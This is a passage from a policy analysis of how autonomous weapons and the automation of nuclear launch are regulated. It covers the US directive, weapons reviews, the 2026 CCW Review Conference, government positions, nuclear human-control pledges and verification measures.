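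Under the directive's 2023 edition, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from the reviews, including operator-supervised systems that defend staffed installations, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous. These defensive systems must target equipment, not people. The directive does not apply to mines.

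A Phalanx gun on a crewed ship fits the exemption well. Patriot seems to fit when it guards a staffed base, although a senior review might examine problems like those it had in 2003. A drone that searches an area for vehicles would need both approvals, whether programmers wrote its recogniser by hand or trained it. The exemption therefore depends on the weapon's task and supervision, and could cover one weapon but not another with the same software.

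The directive requires retesting after changes that result from machine learning. This is demanding but possible when engineers retrain a recogniser between missions. It is very hard to reconcile with learning during a mission, because each update could invalidate the last test and nobody can retest the system in the middle of a battle. The directive doesn't ban learning during a mission, but an officer who took the retesting requirement seriously would have a strong reason to switch it off.

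The table compares these rules. A vehicle-hunting drone stands for the learning-based systems.

| Rule | Patriot in automatic mode | Drone with a frozen recogniser | The same drone with online learning | Pressure mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW characterisation | Covered | Covered | Covered | Debatable, since a weight threshold barely "identifies" anything |
| ICRC's anti-personnel ban | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned, unless it learns to target people | Banned, if it counts as an autonomous weapon |
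| China's ban, if it requires all five characteristics | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned if people can stop it | Not banned |
| US senior reviews | Probably exempt when guarding a staffed base | Required | Required | Outside the directive |

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to review new weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The requirement applies regardless of the weapon's technology.

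A reviewer usually begins by identifying the weapon's intended use and checking whether any treaty bans the weapon outright. The reviewer then asks whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. For an autonomous weapon, answering the last question requires test results from conditions like those of the intended use. The reviewer can then limit approval to certain places or tasks, such as use against ships but not against vehicles in towns.

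A review of a fixed-rule weapon can go out of date when its use changes, as Patriot's did between Europe and Saudi Arabia. A weapon with a trained model may also change faster than lawyers can review it. If engineers retrain a recogniser every two weeks and a full review takes three months, there will be six newer versions by the time the lawyers finish reviewing one. They could approve a range of updates in advance if each new version must pass set tests, and carry out a full review only when a version fails or its task changes. With online learning, the model keeps changing during use, so there is no fixed version to review.

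Sari also warns that if any sensor or program that might contribute to an autonomous attack counts as part of the weapon, states may have to review equipment that nobody would normally call a weapon. He finds it unclear whether the expert group intended this.

States do these reviews themselves and seldom publish the results. Some, including Türkiye and the United States, haven't joined the 1977 protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Türkiye told the expert group that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations, and that the elements shouldn't require anyone to share source code or training data. The December 2025 draft only encouraged states to exchange review practices voluntarily.

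Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked the group to delete a phrase that separated the draft's testing and review measures from states' legal obligations, so that these measures would become mandatory. Binding reviews would help, but outsiders couldn't tell a careful review from a superficial one unless states disclosed something about the tests.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's members had to decide what to do with the elements at their Seventh Review Conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks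 to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

Neither proposal survived. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft grew weaker over the final night. A "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. both were gone, reportedly because Russia objected, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

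The expert group has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference's Swiss president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can regulate, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, but the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

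Replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" may matter less than one would expect from the argument over it. The CCW works by consensus, so Russia could have blocked a finished protocol even under a mandate to negotiate one. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" seems more serious, because delegates can now spend much of the two years arguing about whether the instrument should contain any.

### What the governments want

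Support for new rules is broad, though the number of states counted depends on what they are asked to support. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, 70 of them CCW members. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a higher count, taken midway through the November conference. In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution that the ICRC described as calling for the negotiation of an instrument. A state can support negotiations without promising to accept binding rules.

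Treaty supporters argue that existing law leaves too much to interpretation. Austria told the September preparatory meeting that people must always remain in control of these weapons, that differing national approaches could undermine the law, and that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. Bangladesh appealed to self-interest, arguing that states limit weapons when limits protect them better than keeping the weapons would, and that technology may soon overtake their agreements.

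Russia told the same preparatory meeting that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for new preventive bans or restrictions. It considers that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war. It accepts human control as an important way of ensuring compliance but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. Leaving this decision to states would make an international rule almost impossible to check, because a state could count nearly any arrangement as control.

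The United States has also long argued that existing law is sufficient. Its directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean control over each attack. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, it argued that machines should help commanders and operators carry out their intentions, and that automation can sometimes do this better than manual control. In 2023 the United States and several allies proposed draft articles based on IHL, which would have banned weapons that nobody can use lawfully and required measures to reduce accidents. The United States therefore accepts detailed guidance but not prohibitions that go beyond IHL.

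Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States for the result in November. But Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* relays a report in The Guardian in which diplomats said that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept. The article also lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Its account of Europe is confusing, because it places European states in the same group and then includes Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law.

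### Would neutral rules burden accepted defences?

A rule based on capability covers weapons that navies and armies have used for decades. Governments that own them fear that a treaty could restrict or ban a ship's last defence against a missile.

The rules can cover a weapon without banning it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, many delegations wanted a broad characterisation for this reason, with a separate section to settle what is prohibited and an exclusion clause for any weapon that worried states. Phalanx would meet most of the December 2025 draft unchanged, because it attacks one kind of object at short range, a sailor can stop it, and it doesn't rewrite its own firing rule. The main extra burden would be documenting these features.

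Patriot would face more restrictions, but mostly where its record suggests they are needed. In crowded airspace, the rule on effects might require stricter criteria or human approval of each shot. These precautions can let a real missile through, so a commander under attack might reasonably reject them. A blanket exemption for air defences would avoid this dilemma, but it would ignore the danger to friendly aircraft and airliners nearby. An exemption that depended on the surroundings would be better, such as one for short-range guns in places where almost nothing harmless can match the target profile.

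Including old weapons also gives negotiators evidence. The Strategist's *Balancing the lopsided debate on autonomous weapon systems* points out that if autonomous weapons are defined as something that doesn't exist yet, people can discuss only possible harms and benefits. Air defences have a record of actual harms and benefits. That record can mislead, though, because a gun's success at sea provides little evidence about how a system trained to recognise targets would perform in a city.

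Neutral wording also has a weakness. "Anticipate the effects" is good advice for every weapon, but it gives a commander no warning that a recogniser tested in summer may fail in snow. For a trained model, that warning is often the most useful part of the guidance.

### Would rules on learning miss the simple weapons?

The argument for regulating learning is that it creates problems that weapons running on written rules don't have. Nobody can read a learned target profile, retraining can change behaviour that engineers meant to keep, and online learning can change behaviour after testing. A treaty limited to learning systems would address these problems directly without restricting rule-based weapons such as Phalanx.

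A treaty that restricted only learning systems would leave out some of the most dangerous weapons. A cheap drone could carry a heat sensor and one hand-coded rule to fly at anything warm and about the size of a person. It would contain no trained model, and it couldn't distinguish a soldier from a child. A drone with a trained recogniser might spare the child, but the treaty would restrict only that drone. An army that wanted to avoid the treaty could choose the cruder weapon.

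Deciding what counts as learning would be difficult too. Engineers built the collision-avoidance rule for ACAS Xu both as a table and as neural networks, and the two versions give the aircraft nearly the same advice. A treaty that regulated learning systems might cover the networks but not the table. It is also unclear how such a treaty should treat a handwritten rule whose threshold was chosen by a computer from thousands of recorded examples. A definition based on selecting and attacking targets avoids these questions. *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, published by the Danish research institute DIIS, recommended this approach after the expert group's first meeting in 2017.

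A sensible treaty would limit targets, area, time and surroundings for all autonomous weapons, whether or not they use a trained model, then add a few duties for those that do. A model's weights should stay fixed during a mission unless a state can show that any learning leaves the target profile unchanged. Each retrained version should pass tests in the conditions where the army intends to use it, and the weapon should record which version made each attack. The heat-seeking drone would break the general limits. The extra duties would not apply to Phalanx, because it has no trained model.

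The record of versions would be most useful to a state's own investigators, since foreign inspectors would have to trust that it was complete.

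## Limits on automating nuclear launch

No treaty specifically limits how far a nuclear-armed state may automate a launch. The CCW talks concern conventional weapons. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans nuclear arms, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The existing limits are a few government statements, one American law and a UN resolution. An American bill also proposed limits but never passed. These measures differ in what they place under human control and in whether they cover automation other than AI.

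### Promises, laws and a failed bill

France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) made the broadest promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*. They undertook to keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing or carrying out their decisions about using nuclear weapons. This covers the analysis that reaches a leader as well as the steps that carry out an order. The promise doesn't mention AI, so it applies equally to older kinds of automation. The document is a working paper and creates no legal duty. The three governments wrote it for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from acquiring such weapons.

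In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording doesn't cover the information behind the decision or the systems that carry it out. It was also a political statement rather than a treaty.

The American law is section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Its operative part, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI legislation as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, is a statement of policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". As an act of Congress, it has more authority than a speech, but it sets no penalty, bans no spending and requires no reports. The section also says that AI could help protect early-warning networks.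 *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, reads it as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the final authorisation.

The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, a U.S. Senate bill from Edward Markey and three colleagues, would have gone further by barring federal funding. The ban covered using an autonomous weapon system without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for such a launch. The bill defined meaningful human control as human control of the selection and engagement of targets, and of the time, location and manner of use. Despite the bill's title, neither its ban nor its definitions mention AI. AGORA's entry lists the bill as defunct.

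Its drafting also left a gap, because the section's heading refers to funds to "deploy" such a system but the text forbids spending only to "use" one. A government could have argued that it was free to build and maintain an automatic launch system. The ban would then have applied only once the system launched a weapon, too late for a spending rule to have much effect.

The UN General Assembly (2025) adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, on 1 December 2025. In the first paragraph, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". In the second, which covers only systems that use AI, it urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use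 of nuclear weapons". Despite the word "demands", the resolution isn't legally binding.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that, of the nine nuclear-armed states, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the text, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. France, the United Kingdom and the United States said that the text ignored the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. Pakistan thought it overlooked other dangers, as well as differences in how states run their command systems and what they disclose about them.

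The three Western states had already promised in 2022 much of what the first paragraph demands, so their votes don't show that they reject human control. France and Britain didn't vote against a wider resolution on military AI, which the United Nations says passed by 167 to 5. They seem to have objected to this text, or to the General Assembly setting any terms for nuclear command.

### What changed in 2026

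The NPT's members held a review conference in New York in April and May 2026. The first draft of its final document called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. Several delegations wanted the draft to mention decisions on using the weapons as well. Cambodia said that nobody should delegate such a decision to an automated system, a wording that would cover fixed rules as well as AI.

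Russia objected that the reference was unnecessary, and it was removed. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the issue as a bargaining chip. This conclusion may be too broad, since they describe only Russia's objection, and InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed the language in earlier drafts. South Asia Monitor's *Slow Drift Towards Catastrophe* says that the final draft only acknowledged that discussion of emerging technologies should continue.

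Even the original wording would not have been adopted. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, largely because of a dispute over Iran. The next conference is in 2031.

The American position stayed largely the same after the change of president. In March 2026 a senior Pentagon official said that the department considered the 2018 nuclear posture review sufficient and had no plans for a new one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. This left the status of the 2022 review unclear, including its promise to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to" informing or carrying out the president's decisions. The Trump administration's report to the NPT conference repeated the promise, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human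 in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). The new version omits the phrase "all actions critical to". Taken literally, it might require only one person somewhere in the process, though nothing suggests that the administration meant to weaken the policy.

India told a UN committee in October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). By early December, 75 states at the first review conference of the nuclear ban treaty had called for full human control, ETV Bharat (2026) reports, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

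The United States and China made little visible progress in turning their 2024 statement into practical rules. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle of human control. At the NPT conference, a Chinese official dismissed an American proposal for multilateral arms control talks as an attempt to shift responsibility. In the UN Security Council that September, the United States rejected global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews (2026).

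### Russia's position

Russia says that people control its nuclear weapons, but it resists international wording on the subject. Its report to the 2026 conference promises "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", as translated in Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026). The report also says that the president decides whether to use them and that this approach is "an absolute constant" despite new technology. *Messages from Moscow* describes the statement as encouraging and says its writer had not seen Russia make one like it before.

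Russia still voted against resolution 80/23, arguing that the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter first. Yet in its 2026 report, Russia says it won't pursue risk reduction through that group, so it is unclear where the discussion would happen. Russia also opposes the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law doesn't clearly define it. Russia sponsored a UN resolution on AI in November 2026 that passed in committee by 79 to 57, but the resolution excludes military uses.

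Russia's promise in the report of "strict control at the level of the country's highest military and political leadership" is hard to reconcile with Perimeter, which passes authority to a bunker when the General Staff stops answering. Russia could reply that the leaders exercised their control by switching the system on.

### Three designs under the same words

Three imaginary systems show what the different texts cover:

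- **A fixed-rule retaliation system.** A leader switches it on in a crisis. If sensors then detect nuclear explosions and contact with headquarters is lost, a computer orders the launch. This is Perimeter without the bunker officers.
- **A trained warning classifier.** A model examines satellite images and labels each flash as a missile or something harmless. Officers see the labels and brief the president.
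- **A language model adviser.** It summarises reports and ranks the options for the president, who decides.

| Text | Fixed-rule retaliation system | Trained warning classifier | Language model adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 three-country promise | Applies, and nobody takes part in the final steps | Applies, because it informs the decision | Applies, because it informs the decision |
| Biden–Xi statement | Applies, but a state could call activation the decision | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
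| Section 1638 | Doesn't apply without AI | Applies, but people still carry out the president's order | Applies, but people still carry out the president's order |
| Block Nuclear Launch bill | Probably applied | Didn't apply while people chose targets and ordered the launch | Didn't apply while people chose targets and ordered the launch |
| Resolution 80/23, first paragraph | Applies | Applies | Applies if the model is part of the command system |
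| Resolution 80/23, second paragraph | Doesn't apply without AI | Applies, but the model may still advise | Applies if the model is part of the command system, but it may still advise |

Policies worded in terms of AI do not cover the first design, the only one of the three that can launch anything by itself. Mennesson and Harjani define AI in nuclear command as systems trained on large datasets, rather than systems that follow pre-programmed rules. Under that definition, a government could build a fully automatic retaliation system and still comply with section 1638. If engineers then replaced a handwritten seismic threshold with a small trained detector, the same machine would conflict with the policy, even though it would be no more automatic than before.

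"Decision to use" has the opposite weakness, because it covers the choice itself, whatever the technology, but not the advice that leads to it. A president with eight minutes to decide and a screen showing 200 incoming missiles formally controls the decision, even if a classifier misclassified sunlight as rocket motors. Only the 2022 phrase about "informing" decisions directly covers this problem. But the paper doesn't define "control" or "involvement", so a government could claim to keep its promise by having an aide approve a model's summary before the president reads it.

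The bill probably covered the retaliation system, but its definition of "autonomous weapons system" leaves some doubt. The definition comes from the Pentagon's directive, which refers to weapons that select and engage targets after activation. In a retaliation system, planners may have assigned every missile its target years earlier, so a lawyer could argue that the machine determines only when the missiles are fired and doesn't select targets. The bill's definition of human control includes the time of use, but this matters only if the system counts as an autonomous weapon.

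### Is switching it on enough?

A leader who activates a retaliation system has made a conditional decision to launch if certain things happen. People often make conditional decisions, and we normally hold them responsible for the result. On this view, a human has made the launch decision in advance, which satisfies the Biden–Xi wording.

The objection is that the leader decides before anyone has attacked, and so can't know who will cause the explosions, whether they will be deliberate, or whether a ceasefire will be minutes away. An officer with standing orders could notice such things and hesitate, but the machine checks only the conditions it was given.

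Banning every decision made in advance would be a mistake, however. Submarine captains' sealed letters also contain advance decisions, but these take effect only if a person reads them after the attack and acts. A ban on advance instructions would cover these letters too, and would push states with submarines to find another way to survive the loss of their leaders.

A better rule would allow a nuclear launch only if a person orders it after learning of the event it responds to, and only if that person is free to refuse. This would forbid the first of the three designs, as well as the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed for the United States. It would allow sealed letters, and also Perimeter if the bunker officers really may refuse. The rule would apply equally to handwritten and trained software.

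That rule would do nothing about a misleading classifier or adviser, since a person would still give the order. Those systems need different rules. Officers should see the sensor readings behind a classifier's label and a report from a source that doesn't share its software. A leader should know which parts of a briefing a language model wrote. Such rules can't guarantee good judgement in eight minutes, but they give people a reason to question the machine's output.

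### What outsiders could find out

A rival would want to know whether a state had kept its promise of human control over nuclear launch. Different sources of evidence show different things about a launch system, but none easily shows whether a person must act before a launch.

Satellites can photograph silos, antennas and bunker entrances, and detect missile launches, but they can't show what caused a launch. American intelligence tracked the 1984 test of Perimeter and at first saw nothing unusual.

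Launch exercises can help show whether a person reviews each order, because someone monitoring the signals can time the gap between an order and a launch. If missiles always fire within two seconds of a signal, nobody is reading it first. A five-minute gap is much weaker evidence that someone is, since a computer can be programmed to wait.

Inspectors could see a control room with keys and people in it. To find out whether the missiles can fire without those people, they would have to examine wiring and software, perhaps at another site.

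States can declare who may order a launch and under what conditions. Outsiders can compare these declarations with exercises and with accounts from defectors or retired officers. Such insiders have revealed the most about Perimeter so far, but only years after it went on duty.

Governments have strong reasons to hide the rest. An enemy who knew the exact conditions for a launch could try to keep them from being met, for example by keeping one communication line alive while destroying everything else. Knowledge of the message format might help someone forge an order, and hackers who saw the code could find flaws to exploit. A state whose system works badly would also want to hide that.

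The political climate makes disclosure even less likely. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026, and Strategic Simplicity notes that Russia had already refused to carry out the treaty's verification measures. Russia warns in its 2026 report that more transparency doesn't automatically reduce risk. In a statement reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), China argues that openness about intentions and policies matters most in practice, and gives its promise never to use nuclear weapons first as an example.

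### Why reading the code wouldn't settle it

Suppose that a state nevertheless let foreign inspectors read its launch software. They would have to establish five things:

1. The code requires a human order in every case.
2. The program in the computer was built from that code.
3. No other computer or circuit can send a launch order.
4. Every other site uses the same program.
5. Nobody changes anything after the inspectors leave.

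Cryptographic hashes could help with the second, fourth and fifth. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different string. The state could give inspectors the hash of its approved program, and they could check on later visits that the program still matched it. Inspectors could hold the hash without seeing the code, and the state could then use it after an accident to prove which version it had been running.

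But if the state's own computer calculates the hash, that computer could keep a clean copy of the program for inspections and run another. To prevent this, inspectors would need to attach their own equipment to the memory of a nuclear command computer, and few governments would allow that. Checking the hash would also not detect the third item, a separate system that the inspectors never see.

That third item makes launch automation harder to police than mines or missiles. A state needs thousands of forbidden mines to gain much from them, but only one automatic trigger. If a state had 100 command sites and cheating required changes at five of them, inspectors who chose 10 sites at random would have about a 42% chance of visiting at least one of the five. If cheating required only one hidden computer, their chance of visiting its site would be 10%, and lower still if the computer was at an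 unlisted site.

A country's own auditors have much better prospects. GAO's staff read the Patriot software after the failure at Dhahran, and officials with the right clearances could examine launch software too. Congress could require a yearly certificate that no nuclear weapon can launch without a human order, and have auditors test that claim. The result would be useful even if foreign governments didn't believe it, because a state is safer if it prevents its own machines from starting a war by mistake, even when its rival cheats. If Russia secretly automated its retaliation, the United States would gain very little by doing the same.

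### Checking a single human step

Inspectors might not need to see the whole system. To verify nuclear warheads, engineers have designed instruments that examine a secret object and show inspectors only a yes or a no. A similar approach could work for a launcher.

Every silo could have a hand-operated switch that physically breaks the firing circuit. Inspectors would pick a silo at random, and the crew would disconnect the missile's engine and connect a lamp in its place. The host country would then send a launch order twice, first with the switch open and then with it closed. The lamp should stay dark the first time and light up the second, which would show that the order was real. The inspectors would learn that this silo can't fire until somebody closes the switch, without seeing any codes, software or launch conditions.

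The host could cheat with a hidden wire that bypasses the switch or a motor that closes it. Letting inspectors examine the switch and the cables on either side would make this harder, and choosing the silo at random would force the host to hide the trick in every silo it wanted to automate. The method works best for silos. It is difficult to apply to missiles on trucks, whose locations are secret, and practically impossible to apply to submarines at sea.

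It also proves only that a person acts, not that the person exercises judgement. A crew may have orders to close the switch whenever a light comes on. The step still has some value, because it would bring back the local crews that Perimeter's command rockets bypass, and some of them might question the order.

Kimball's proposal is less demanding and the closest to current diplomacy. Under it, the nuclear powers would negotiate a binding declaration on effective human control over nuclear use, together with shared practices for reducing the risks of AI. This wouldn't solve verification, but officials in each government could cite the declaration against proposals for an automatic system, and a government would be more embarrassed if such a system were later discovered.

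### Measures that need no software inspection

States can also make automatic launch less tempting or less dangerous without inspecting code. According to UNIDIR's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the nuclear-weapon states generally focus more on arms control, while other states focus on reducing deployments and stockpiles. The table compares five measures by how they would address automation and how far outsiders could verify them.

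| Measure | Effect on automatic launch | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| End launch on warning | Removes the reason to connect warning sensors to missiles | Very little, because it is a plan |
| Lower alert levels | An order launches nothing nuclear until people refit the warheads | Silos fairly well, submarines poorly |
| Hotlines | Useful only while a person can still stop the launch | Whether the line works |
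| Launch notification | Helps people, or a written rule, recognise a test | Whether each observed launch had a notice |
| Survivable forces | Weakens the case for a dead hand | Numbers of submarines and launchers, but not how well they would survive |

**Ending launch on warning** means waiting until warheads have exploded before launching. None of the false alarms of 1979 to 1995 could then have led to a launch. One objection is that this could weaken deterrence, because an enemy might be more willing to attack if it expected to destroy missiles in their silos. A country with submarines at sea has a strong reply, because the attacker would still face retaliation from weapons it can't find. The reply is weaker for a country that keeps most of its warheads in silos, which would have to change its forces as well as its plans. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States also promised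 procedures that allow leaders "sufficient time to gather information". That promise seems hard to keep while relying on launch on warning against a missile fired from a submarine near the coast.

**Lowering alert levels** goes further by making a quick launch physically impossible. For example, a state could store warheads away from their missiles, so that preparing them takes hours or days. India has sponsored a yearly UN resolution calling for such steps since 1998. Of the five measures, only lowering alert levels would prevent an automatic system from causing a nuclear strike even if it malfunctioned completely, because its launch order would reach missiles without warheads.

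Critics reply that removing warheads from missiles could make a crisis worse. Both sides would rush to refit them, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike. If one side needed 24 hours and the other secretly needed only six, the slower side would be exposed for 18 hours. The danger is real, but it depends on what the faster side could gain by striking. If the slower side kept some armed submarines at sea, the faster side would still face retaliation. Crews could still launch those submarines' missiles by mistake, so the measure would reduce the number of weapons open to mistaken launch but not eliminate the risk.

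Sampling also works much better here than it does for software, because a country would have to rearm many silos to gain an advantage by cheating. If 50 out of 400 silos secretly held armed missiles, inspectors who opened 20 at random would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one.

Not aiming missiles at other countries is a weak safeguard. The United States, the United Kingdom and France say they don't target any other state's territory, and Russia lists non-targeting among the measures it will continue. But targets are stored as computer data, so outsiders can't verify these promises, and crews could quickly restore the targets.

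**Hotlines** let leaders ask each other about a suspicious signal before they respond. They are useful even though an attacker would lie to gain time, because a leader doesn't have to believe the answer and can compare it with sensor data while waiting. The risk of a few minutes' delay again depends on whether enough weapons would survive an attack. A hotline is useless if a system can launch without human approval, so automation would undermine one of the few measures that nuclear rivals already accept.

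**Launch notification** is also fairly uncontroversial. China has voluntarily told other countries about missile launches and signed an agreement on notifications, and Russia says it will continue its own. A notice gives the place and time of a single launch, so an enemy could not use it to disguise an attack with hundreds of missiles as a test. The bigger concern is that a notice may never reach the radar crews, as apparently happened with the Norwegian rocket in 1995. Governments should send notices directly to these crews and require them to confirm receipt.

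Survivable forces, such as submarines and mobile missiles, give leaders less reason to automate anything, because retaliation remains possible after an attack. Supporters of automatic retaliation can object that surviving weapons aren't enough if nobody is left to give the order. Airborne command posts and delegated authority address this problem, with the drawbacks already described. New detection technology could one day make submarines easier to find, which is a reason to keep more than one kind of survivable weapon, but the technology would take years to threaten a whole fleet.

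These forces can also alarm a rival. Submarines close to its coast give its leaders a reason to automate their response, so patrol areas matter as much as numbers. Kimball proposes that the five NPT nuclear powers stop adding strategic launchers. He counts fewer than 800 each for Russia and the United States, about 550 for China, and about 96 for Britain and France together. He argues that a freeze at those levels would leave each country able to retaliate, and that each could verify the others' compliance with its own intelligence.

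Many states without nuclear weapons distrust this approach for a different reason. Sethi and Samudra report that the New Agenda Coalition, a group that includes Brazil, Ireland and South Africa, told the 2026 conference that disarmament shouldn't have to wait for "strategic stability". Its members fear that nuclear powers will treat safer arsenals as a reason to keep them. That concern is fair for survivable forces, which usually mean buying new weapons, but it applies much less to storing warheads separately, since stored warheads are easier to count and dismantle.
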